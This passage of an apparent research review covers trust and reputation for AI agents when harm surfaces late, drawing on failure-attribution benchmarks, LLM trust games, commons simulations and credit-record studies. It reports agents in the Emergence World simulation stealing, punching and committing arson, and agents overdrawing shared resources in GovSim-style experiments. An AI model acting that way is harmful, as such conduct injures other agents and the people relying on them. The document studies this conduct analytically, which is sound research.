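In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can use logs to trace a team's failure to the mistake that caused it. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs came from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a single hand-built system. Three experts labelled the earliest decisive error in each log, meaning the first mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The labelling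 took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. Random choice would have found the step about 11.6% of the time on the same average. On the logs from algorithm-built teams, no method beat chance at finding the step unless GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the task. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

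Newer models are better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure. The preprint *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on Who&When. On the hand-built system, Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time. Judging from the percentages, this test appears to have used only 28 logs, so the score would mean 23 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 92%. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method, run with three different models, named the right agent in only 41% to 47% of all 184 logs.

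*LongRCA Bench*, a preprint by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), is the test closest to late harm. It collects 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. A median of 48 steps followed the original error, close to the 50 in the coding case. The paper's best method first picks out suspicious steps, then compares each with the instructions that led to it, to see whether the agent made the error or inherited it.

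| Test | Best accuracy for agent | Best accuracy for step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams, 2026 models | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system, 2026 models | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, all cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 cases, five models | 64.5% | 31.5% |

The two figures in a row may come from different models or methods. Always naming the most frequent culprit for each type of task would score 40.3% on the full LongRCA set, so 51.1% is less impressive than it looks. The low scores cannot be attributed to delay alone, because accuracy did not fall consistently as more steps followed the error, and the benchmark's tasks differ from those in Who&When.

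Some of the apparent errors come from uncertain labels. When two people labelled the same LongRCA failure, they agreed on the responsible agent 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several people's labels and allows more than one step to be at fault. Another remedy is creating failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 such failures. Each was made by inserting one error into a successful run, which was kept only if it then failed. These labels are more certain, but the runs average only 7.5 steps.

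Labels also reflect a choice about responsibility. If an instruction contains an error and the recipient follows it faithfully, LongRCA's rules place the decisive error in the instruction. A reputation system that assigned blame this way would give recipients little reason to question what they receive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that harm can spread quickly down a long chain if each agent passes on any request that triggers no safety filter. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human, which suggests that a recipient should bear some of the blame when it had good reason to object.

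### What these error rates would do to a reputation

Suppose five agents each do one job per step, and one of them causes a harm on every tenth job. The tracer names the right agent with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. The gap between the faulty agent's recorded failure rate and that of an innocent one then shrinks to a fraction

q − (1 − q)/4

of its true size. At q = 0.511, the faulty agent's recorded rate is 5.1% instead of 10%, and each innocent agent has a rate of 1.2% instead of zero. The ranking is still right on average. After about 12 harms, the faulty agent's lead over any one colleague is about two standard deviations.

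This agrees with Zhang, Yin and colleagues' finding that, on the hand-built system, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall, despite many mistakes in individual cases. An operator could therefore use an inaccurate tracer to decide which agent to repair. It would be a bad basis for taking an agent's deposit over a single harm, because the wrong agent would be charged almost half the time.

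Fading removes much of the benefit of averaging. At λ = 0.9, the score's ten-job limit means that it covers only one harm on average in this example, so the scores would mostly reflect whichever agent the tracer had named last. A scar preserves a record of more harms, but it also preserves each false accusation.

Averaging does not correct mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose that whenever the tracer misses the coding agent, it names the billing agent, where the wrong dates first became visible. At the 41% to 47% accuracy in *DeFA*, the tracer would blame the billing agent more often than the coding agent, and a longer record would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

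Identifying the wrong step also matters if the record dates a harm by the act that caused it. With λ = 0.9, dating the act 20 steps too late makes the failure count about eight times as much as it should. In LongRCA, 38% of pairs of human labels were more than 20 steps apart. If the operator replaced the agent's model between the actual step and the labelled one, the record could also attribute the failure to the wrong model.

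The benchmarks are easier than the coding case in some respects, because their tracers know that the run failed, have one complete log, and face no agent trying to shift the blame. The date script is easier in another respect, because an investigator can correct it, rerun it on the new supplier's records, and see whether the wrong dates disappear. Rerunning a team of language models is less conclusive because the agents may act differently each time, so the investigator would have to compare failure rates over many runs.

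## Experiments with language-model agents

In the simulations described so far, the designer writes a formula for how trust rises and falls. A language-model agent has no such formula and decides whom to rely on from whatever record of past dealings its prompt contains, so researchers have to measure whether its trust changes in the way those formulas describe.

### Trust as the willingness to skip a check

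The preprint *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how often agents pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents play an escape game in which each holds one of four arithmetic puzzles. The team escapes when an agent volunteers a password made up of all four correct answers. An agent cannot see the others' answers, only who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle. In each round it can pass, volunteer a password, or spend one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it itself. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteers it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless checking is also dangerous.

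Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, called D, followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. Chen tested six models and compared each with a memoryless version, which remembered nothing from earlier games. If a model with memory checks less often than its memoryless version, Chen counts the difference as trust. There were at least 50 games for each memoryless version, five runs with a reliable D, and ten runs of eleven games for each pattern of failures.

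The table gives the average number of checks per game, apparently for the three agents together, and the share of those checks aimed at D.

| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in game 1 | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
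| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checks by 58% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut its by 41%, but Chen's main table and statistical appendix are inconsistent on whether that drop is statistically significant. The number of checks by Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

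A failure in the first game affected the models very differently. Over the ten reliable games that followed, Opus kept about 78% of the reduction in checking it made for a partner that never failed, and GPT-5.1 kept about 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept none of it. Sonnet checked as often as if D had never failed, which does not fit Chen's general statement that checking settled well above the trusting level.

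Chen reports that checking decreased as D kept answering correctly, but that for most language models it did not return to the trusting level within eleven games. That agrees with the models of slow recovery, but the comparison is imperfect because the runs with a reliable D had no fixed length. They continued until behaviour settled, so a longer run would include more games with few checks and have a lower average.

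### Failures after a good start

In another set of runs, D answered correctly for three games and then failed in games 4 and 5. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 with a reliable partner, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages exclude the two games in which D failed but include the three before them, so they probably understate the rise in checking.

When the two failures came in games 4 and 5, after a good start, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D in the last three games, compared with 55% when the failures came in games 1 and 2. The good start instead raised the share from 82% to 92% for GPT-5.1 and from 21% to 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A score that gives less weight to older events would predict these increases, because failures in games 4 and 5 are more recent, but it would not predict the decrease for Opus.

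The spacing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen argues that simple counting cannot explain this, since the spaced failures include a more recent one. But three of the nine games in the spaced average took place before the second failure. With λ = 0.9, the failures would have an average weight of 1.16 over those games when spaced and 1.29 when adjacent, so a fading score would also lead to more checks on D after adjacent failures. It would not produce a gap as large as Sonnet's, however, and Chen's charts show the difference persisting in later games.

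### Who comes under suspicion

After one early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the agent responsible, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team. After two adjacent failures, which gave stronger evidence, the Claude models also concentrated their checks on the agent responsible.

A share can mislead when the total changes. Multiplying the share by the total shows that GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.56 times per game after the failure, compared with 0.20 for the memoryless version, so it trusted D less than it would a stranger. Opus checked D about 0.52 times per game, compared with about 1.18 for its memoryless version, so it checked D less than half as often as it would a stranger, even though D had failed once.

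Chen treats checks of innocent teammates as a burden that one bad agent places on the whole team. But if a late harm is hard to trace, checking everyone also guards against blaming the wrong agent. In this game, a conflict between endorsements identified one puzzle and therefore one agent. GPT-5.1's narrow focus would be riskier with the tracing methods that name the wrong agent about half the time.

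GPT-5.1 scored highest and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest under every pattern of failures. In the runs with failures, 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents happened because nobody volunteered. This is evidence against constant checking where hesitation does harm and a check exposes any error, which is not true of the date script. In Chen's game, a wrong answer from D takes effect in the same game, so the study measures how trust responds to harm that arrives promptly.

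### Reputation and gossip

Chen's agents could not warn one another about D. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, tested whether agents that can pass on their opinions keep cooperating. In its system, RepuNet, each agent writes an opinion of its partner after every encounter, as a sentence and a number from −1 to 1. It also writes an opinion of how others see it. If an encounter leaves it pleased or displeased, it can tell a third agent, which judges how credible the gossip is and updates its own opinion. Each agent then decides whether to form, keep or cut a network link with its partner.

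RepuNet has no decay factor. Each new opinion replaces the old one, and the language model determines how much of the old one to keep. The record has no field for the date of the act, so if the billing firm's complaint arrived at step 50, the model alone would determine whether it counted as old or new evidence.

Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, five times in each of three scenarios. They instructed some agents to be self-interested and the others to be cooperative. The first scenario is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. In the second, agents decide whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gives money to a trustee that has promised a certain split. The money doubles, and the trustee then keeps or breaks the promise. The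 table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, with its spread.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% ± 4 | 85% ± 3 | 98% ± 2 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% ± 4 | 81% ± 4 | 96% ± 1 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% ± 21 | 29% ± 7 | 26% ± 34 |
| Neither | 9% ± 7 | 19% ± 6 | 17% ± 8 |

Reputation accounts for most of the gain, and gossip adds only two to four points. Results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar for two other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

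The experiment does not show how much of this comes from information about partners. RepuNet also prompts each agent to consider how others see it, which may itself encourage good conduct. A version in which agents wrote opinions of themselves but never saw anyone else's record would separate the two effects.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. If agents prefer to pass on praise, news of a late harm would spread slowly, which would benefit an attacker that exploits slow news. But around 85% of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end, so there may have been little bad conduct to report. A fairer test would compare how often agents pass on good and bad experiences.

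In all three scenarios, each agent forms its opinion right after the encounter. A broken promise is visible as soon as the trustee divides the money, and no cooperative act later turns out to have been harmful.

### Ignoring a track record

An agent may also make little use of a peer's history that is in its prompt. In the preprint *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with about three billion parameters. They trained the models to answer maths and coding questions after seeing the answers of two peers. The prompt also included five earlier rounds, in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong.

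At test time, the researchers swapped the peers' roles for the current question, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record would follow that peer, and its accuracy would fall sharply. The table gives accuracy when the peers showed their reasoning.

| Model and task | Usual roles | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
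| Llama, maths | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Swapping the roles made little difference. The models plainly depended on their peers, because accuracy fell steeply when both peers were wrong, but they judged the answers in front of them and largely ignored who had been right before. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 37 maths and 74 coding questions, so one maths question would be worth 2.7 points. When peers gave answers without reasoning, swapping the roles changed accuracy by between −10.8 and +8.2 points.

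The models may have both neglected the record and failed to interpret it. The history lists past questions and each peer's answers but doesn't mark which answers were correct, so a small model has to grade them itself. A reputation system would normally provide those grades.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The model is first given only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It is then given the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. In the strongest version, the model must also name the most reliable peer, and training rewards it for naming the right one. With reasoning shown, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both tasks.

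They then tested larger models, without further training, on harder questions with four peers. One peer was always right, and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. On 40 science questions with reasoning hidden, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36 correct answers to 40 and GPT-5.2 from 37 to 39. With ordinary peers instead of deceptive ones, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 36 to 34. The baseline in these tests had no history, so the gains may come from the history rather than the two stages. The researchers ran the role swap, which revealed the neglect, on small models, so their results do not show that larger models have the same weakness.

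The two-stage method creates a new risk. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles under this method, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%, because it now followed the peer with the good record. Following that peer is desirable if the record is sound. But the coding agent has a perfect record at step 49, and an agent that has learned to rely on records would trust it even more. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable peer may later fail, but they leave changes in reliability to future research. In their histories, a peer that is reliable in the first round stays reliable through all five.

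### Resources that run down

Experiments that give language models a shared resource, much like the apples in Harvest, come closer to modelling long-term harm. Piatti and colleagues introduced the best-known of these, GovSim, in 2024. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five agents running on the same model share a resource such as a lake of fish, and each privately decides every month how much to take. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the pool holds at most 100 units, whatever remains after each harvest doubles up to that limit, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. A run lasts up to twelve rounds.

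The five agents can each take 10 units per round from a full pool forever, since the remaining 50 double to 100. If each takes 12, the pool falls from 100 to 80 after one round and to 40 after two. In the third round they ask for 60 units but only 40 are left, so they exhaust the resource.

Few of the original models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of a harvest. It also cites a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents sustained shared resources better when they explicitly considered future consequences. But greater reasoning ability did not guarantee cooperation in SanctSim, a 2025 experiment where agents could pay to punish free riders. Models built for reasoning more often opted out of punishing, and they free-rode more.

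Harm in GovSim persists, but it isn't hidden for long. At the next round, every agent learns the size of the pool and how much each of the others took. Agents that failed did so even though they waited only one round to see the harm and could tell who had caused it.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, a preprint, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed much of that information. Four copies of one model acted as households that generated electricity by day and needed it at night. Each could store energy privately, reduce its demand, or add to and draw from a shared reserve. The reserve refilled fastest at an intermediate level, and heavy use gradually reduced how much it could hold. The agents were told to maintain their own supply, and they could not communicate or see what the others took.

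The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. All three preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate, and all three overused the reserve when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate. In the 20% case, the agents requested between 1.04 and 1.48 times the maximum refill per round over the first twelve rounds, and the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The same agents later had less energy.

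The loss was avoidable. The researchers calculated that four self-interested households would sustain the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The models' behaviour looked more like that of less patient households. But an agent that planned well for the future and wrongly expected the others to cut back could have produced the same decline, so the result doesn't establish that the models discount the future heavily.

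This is the closest of these experiments to the coding case, because the damage builds up over several rounds and nobody can tell who caused it. But it cannot show how trust changes, because an agent that cannot see the others' withdrawals has no basis for judging any one of them.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

*Emergence World*, a technical report by the company Emergence AI (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes a much longer experiment. The researchers placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as talking, voting, trading and stealing. They kept a log of events, a diary, and a record of their relationships that included how much they trusted one another. They could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

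The table combines the report's survival figures with the crime totals from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's post about the same study. A crime here is a successful punch, theft or act of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 |
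| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The company ran each town several times and reports that the broad pattern was consistent, but these figures come from one run per town, so they don't show how much the totals vary between runs.

Crime totals are a poor predictor of how a town will end. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, yet one lost every agent and the other lost none. GPT-5 mini's agents committed almost no crimes but died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The harm from this neglect came late, though it fell on the agents responsible for it.

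In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached its limit or that the agents had developed some restraint. According to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which is a simpler explanation.

Agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town but none in the town where every agent ran on Claude. Emergence AI suggests that they picked up coercive habits from their neighbours, but says it makes no causal claims about the models. The agents may also have been retaliating, or competing for energy that others had stolen. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could place a Claude agent among scripted neighbours that steal from one another but never from it.

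The simulation ran long enough for harm to accumulate, and its relationship records could show whether trust fell after a theft. But the published measures count each crime when an agent commits it. They do not follow the crime's later effects or compare those effects with changes in trust, which shows that the length of a simulation does not indicate how long a delay it studies.

### An experiment with late harm

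The table sets out when agents in each design could learn of harm, and whether they could tell who had caused it.

| Experiment | When the harm becomes visible | Whether agents can identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | in the same game | usually, by inference |
| RepuNet | at the end of the encounter | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | no outcomes reported | only by grading past answers |
| GovSim | at the next round | yes |
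| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | over the following rounds | no |
| Emergence World | crimes at once, later effects not measured | not tested |

None of these experiments includes a job that passes as good, is followed by many successes on the record, and is then found to have done damage. They therefore don't test whether language-model agents handle that situation sensibly, which is the central question about late harm. Incidents with deployed agents can show how such harm arises, but there is no comparison run in which the same fault surfaced immediately.

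An experiment could isolate the effect of delay by fixing when the client learns of a failed job and varying when the job was done. A model playing the client would receive 60 jobs from a scripted contractor, one per round, and all would pass inspection. At the end of round 60, the client would receive a notice that one job had failed, with the amount of damage it had done. The failed job would be from round 60, 55, 40 or 10, depending on the run, which gives delays of 0, 5, 20 and 50 rounds. The client would then spend 30 rounds choosing between this contractor and a slightly more expensive one, with the option of paying for checks. The number of jobs, the size of the harm and the time since the notice would be the same in every run.

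A client that dates harm by when it arrives would react equally strongly at every delay. One that dates harm by the act, and forgets at λ = 0.9, would hardly react to a failure from round 10. A client that understood hidden faults might react most strongly to that failure, because 50 newer jobs could contain the same fault. If this client also learned from the notice that the contractor had replaced its model at round 30, it should worry less about the newer jobs.

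The experiment would need more runs than Chen's. If the measure is the share of later jobs that go to the original contractor, and its standard deviation between runs is 30 percentage points, ten runs per delay would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 38 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference would take about 36 runs per delay.

Three changes to the set-up would cover the rest of the coding case:

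- The damage falls on another firm's agent, to test whether the client responds to harm it did not suffer.
- The notice describes the damage without naming a job, and the client has to trace it through a log.
- The client carries forward a running summary, as Chen's agents did, instead of the full record. A summary that only calls the contractor reliable would leave the client unable to find the job that failed.

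These versions test how clients choose, but not whether a late penalty deters careless work. To test deterrence, the model would play the contractor and decide on each job whether to pay for a test that prevents a late fault. Comparing runs with and without a shared reputation at each delay would show how quickly deterrence weakens as the delay grows. The contractor would have to keep trading for at least 50 rounds after the last job that counts, and not know when the run ends. Otherwise it could skip the final tests without being penalised.

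## What human markets show when bad records expire

Human markets have kept data long enough to show what happens when an old failure is removed from someone's record. Online auction sites have years of ratings, and credit bureaus have decades of data on loans and defaults.

### A seller's first negative rating

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, built a panel of eBay sellers' histories and compared sales before and after negative ratings. A seller's weekly sales grew by about 5% a week until the first negative rating, then shrank by about 8% a week. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline.

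Later negative ratings did much less damage to sales than the first, and they arrived 25% faster. A seller who has already lost a clean record has less to protect, and may take less care. But buyers may also complain more readily once somebody else has, or the seller's work may have deteriorated for an unrelated reason that caused both the complaints and the lost sales. Negative ratings are not assigned at random, so sellers' histories alone cannot fully separate these explanations.

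Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. This pattern fits both an attacker who builds a good name and then cheats and a failing business that ships late and then closes. In a 2004 version of the paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu add that sellers who leave with poor records may return under a new identity. Others build up good feedback through purchases before they start to sell, although prompt payment is weak evidence of how someone will ship goods.

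### Bankruptcy flags that vanish after ten years

United States law requires credit bureaus to stop reporting a personal bankruptcy ten years after a court declares it. Until then, the person's credit report carries a flag. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used this rule to study forgetting. The flag's removal is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside rule changes one thing on a date unrelated to anyone's conduct. The flag appears when a person's finances collapse, but its removal date is fixed ten years in advance.

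Musto used two sets of files from Experian, a credit bureau. One followed about 44,000 people with flags and 20,000 without, from July 1994 to September 1997. The other followed about 100,000 people monthly from 1997 to 2000. To isolate the effect of removing a flag, Musto compared how people's credit scores changed in the year they lost their flags with how they changed in other years after bankruptcy. The table ranks people by how their scores compared with those of people without flags.

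| Percentile before removal | Extra rise in the year of removal |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| 10–20 | 1.1 |
| 20–30 | 3.2 |
| 30–40 | 10.0 |
| 40–50 | 19.3 |

The flag had held back people with otherwise good files the most. Lenders responded to the new scores. In the highest of three score groups, bank card limits rose by about $1,800 more than usual in the year of removal. In the monthly data, the extra cards began to appear about six months after the flag was removed.

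The gain in scores did not last. In April 1996 the people who had lost their flags scored 6 points higher than their 1994 scores predicted, but by September 1997 they scored 8 points lower. They also owed about $8,200 more than predicted and were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a payment. Musto's estimate implies that a borrower's chance of being late would rise from 10% to about 12%. Musto concludes that removing the flags led to excessive credit and made default more likely.

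The evidence for the later decline is weaker than the evidence for the initial jump, because it rests on a different comparison. Musto compared former bankrupts with people who had no flag, and assumed that if two people had equal scores in 1994, their scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Scores drift towards a typical level, closing about 15% of the gap over this period. If the typical level for former bankrupts were 53 points lower than for the comparison group, drift alone would produce the whole 8-point shortfall. The monthly data also show a decline, but they include only 96 people who lost flags, and the shortfall is statistically clear at 18 months but not at 24.

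### A second test, with bankrupts on both sides

Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared two groups of people who had filed for bankruptcy. People who file under Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code repay part of their debts over three to five years, and credit bureaus remove their flags after seven years. People who file under Chapter 7 give up some assets instead, and keep their flags for ten years. The researchers measured how the gap in outcomes between the groups changed at seven years, when only the Chapter 13 filers lost their flags. The groups differ, but most of their outcomes had moved in parallel before then.

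Dobbie and colleagues studied about 300,000 credit files and found that removing a bankruptcy flag immediately raised credit scores by 9 points. Three years later, card limits, which had earlier averaged $2,784, were $1,328 higher, and card balances were $781 higher. They found no adverse effect within those three years and suggest that Musto's result may be specific to its setting. Their comparison is better suited to the question than Musto's, though it covers a different chapter of the bankruptcy code and flags that were three years younger when removed.

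They also found that the erased information would still have been useful to lenders. Among people with similar earlier scores, those with a recently removed flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a card within three years than those who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. This is consistent with the other finding, because removing a flag can conceal an existing risk without making the person any riskier.

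The same flag was nearly useless for predicting employment. In tax records covering 3.5 million people, removing it changed employment by at most 0.4 percentage points, and a hidden flag did not predict who would still be employed three years later. The effect may be larger in Sweden, where Dobbie and colleagues cite a study by Bos, Breza and Liberman in which erasing defaults raised employment by about 3 percentage points. They suggest that default is much rarer in Sweden, so a record of it is a far worse sign.

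### Why a fixed date differs from gradual decay

A flag that counts fully for ten years and one that keeps 90% of its weight each year carry the same total weight, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. But the fixed flag loses all its weight at the end of the tenth year, while the fading one would lose only about 4% of its original weight during that year. With a fixed date, two people whose bankruptcies are nine and eleven years old look very different to a lender, although their risks are probably similar. Gradual decay would spread the loss of information over many years, so researchers would have no single date on which to look for its effect. The flag studies show that old evidence can remain useful and that a market reacts when it disappears, but they do not measure the effect of a fading score.

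People can also plan for a known removal date. Musto notes that former bankrupts might use credit carefully in the years before it, so that their credit record is otherwise good when the bankruptcy flag is removed. The prospect of removal might also make people more willing to file for bankruptcy.

The law counts the ten years from the court's declaration of bankruptcy, not from the loan, so in effect the period starts when the harm arrives. The law applies only to credit bureaus. On Musto's reading, a lender that lost money in the bankruptcy may keep its own record and refuse the customer forever, so the rule erases the person's reputation without changing that lender's trust in them.

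### The case for erasing records

If a second bad mark does little further harm, as on eBay, a person who already has one has little reason to avoid another. Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, analyse when this justifies forgetting past defaults. In their model, entrepreneurs repeatedly borrow for risky projects, and lenders cannot see how capable they are or how hard they work. Erasing defaults weakens the incentive to work before a default, because failure does less harm to the entrepreneur. It strengthens the incentive afterwards, because the entrepreneur is again grouped with safer borrowers and again has a reputation to lose. If entrepreneurs are patient enough and low effort is not too wasteful, the best law requires some forgetting. Government must enforce it, since no lender would agree to forget.

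Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2024), in *Memory and Markets*, reach a related result for sellers whose quality changes over time. When average quality is low, records that never expire eventually stop all trade. The best policy in their model keeps positive records for a short time and negative records for a long but limited time.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that at each step a good seller has a 10% chance of turning bad and a bad one has a 6.7% chance of recovering, so that 40% of sellers are good in the long run. Buyers trade only with sellers who are more than 50% likely to be good. After a seller is caught doing bad work, the chance that they are good again rises over time, but never above 40%. If the record of the bad work is permanent, nobody hires that seller again. Every seller turns bad sooner or later, so trade eventually ends.

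If each mark expires after 20 steps and buyers see no record of good work, a returning seller has nearly a 40% chance of being good. A good seller does ten good jobs on average before turning bad, so each return brings about four good jobs and one bad one before the next mark. About 80% of the jobs done by sellers without marks are therefore good, and buyers accept these sellers. If buyers could see long positive records, they would prefer sellers with recent successes, and a returning seller would never get a first job.

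The example works only if bad work is discovered quickly. If it took 50 steps to discover, sellers would keep trading in the meantime, the share of good jobs would fall back to about 40%, and buyers would stay away. When harm is discovered quickly, the theory supports letting good records fade faster than bad ones.

Whether bad records should expire also depends on who gains. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, point out that more data lets lenders match prices to the cost of each loan, which raises the total benefit but transfers some of it from borrowers to lenders. They estimate that removing bankruptcy flags substantially benefits people who were once bankrupt, at a modest cost.

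### When every rating is good

A score can also lose its value while the platform keeps every rating. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. In one of them, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work could explain some of this, but an earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards.

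Filippas and colleagues trace the pressure to raters who do not want to harm the person they rate. When most people leave top marks, anything less looks damning, so the next rater feels more pressure to be generous. Evidence from one marketplace supports this account. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public.

Suppose good work once earned five stars 90% of the time and mediocre work 50%, and rating inflation has raised those figures to 98% and 88%. A buyer would now need about five times as many ratings to tell the two apart with the same confidence. Inflation also makes averaging ratings over a long period unfair to established sellers, because their older ratings came from stricter raters. Decay reduces that unfairness by discarding the older ratings, but it doesn't make new ones more informative.

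Biased ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and a survey, and calculated that after 25 transactions a buyer could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. If nearly everyone leaves praise, a rare complaint is strong evidence against a seller, though buyers may not yet have complained about a fault that appears late.

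Software agents do not necessarily share the human reluctance to harm a colleague's prospects, but they may have learned it from the human writing their models were trained on. The gossip in RepuNet was mostly positive, which is a reason to check. Keeping individual ratings private and publishing only a summary might help agents rate candidly, as long as the rated agent could not work out who had complained.

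### What carries over to software agents

The difference between predicting loans and predicting work is a reason to keep separate trust scores for each kind of task an agent does, since its failures at converting dates may not predict how it negotiates. Elul and Gottardi's point about enforcement also applies, because a platform can delete an entry from its shared record, but clients that copied the entry have a strong incentive to keep it.

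The seven- and ten-year limits on people's credit records don't indicate when an agent's record should expire. A bankruptcy still helped to predict missed payments years later because people's habits and finances change slowly, but an operator can replace an agent's model overnight or run a thousand copies of it at once.

Another difference is that credit files include a Social Security number, which a person cannot easily change. Someone who goes bankrupt therefore has to wait for the flag to expire, whereas an operator may be able to register another agent in seconds.

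Credit files do handle one kind of late harm well. A borrower may default years after taking out a loan, but the lender still has the account open, knows who owes the money and reports the default. A platform could copy this by keeping a finished job's record open for later reports, with the agent, its operator and the model version on file. The coding agent's client could then add the failure at step 50 without searching for the job.

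The billing firm would still have no account to report on. Buyers on eBay rate their own purchases and lenders report their own losses, so neither market shows whether a lasting record of harm to outsiders would make anyone more careful.

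## What incidents with deployed AI agents show about delay

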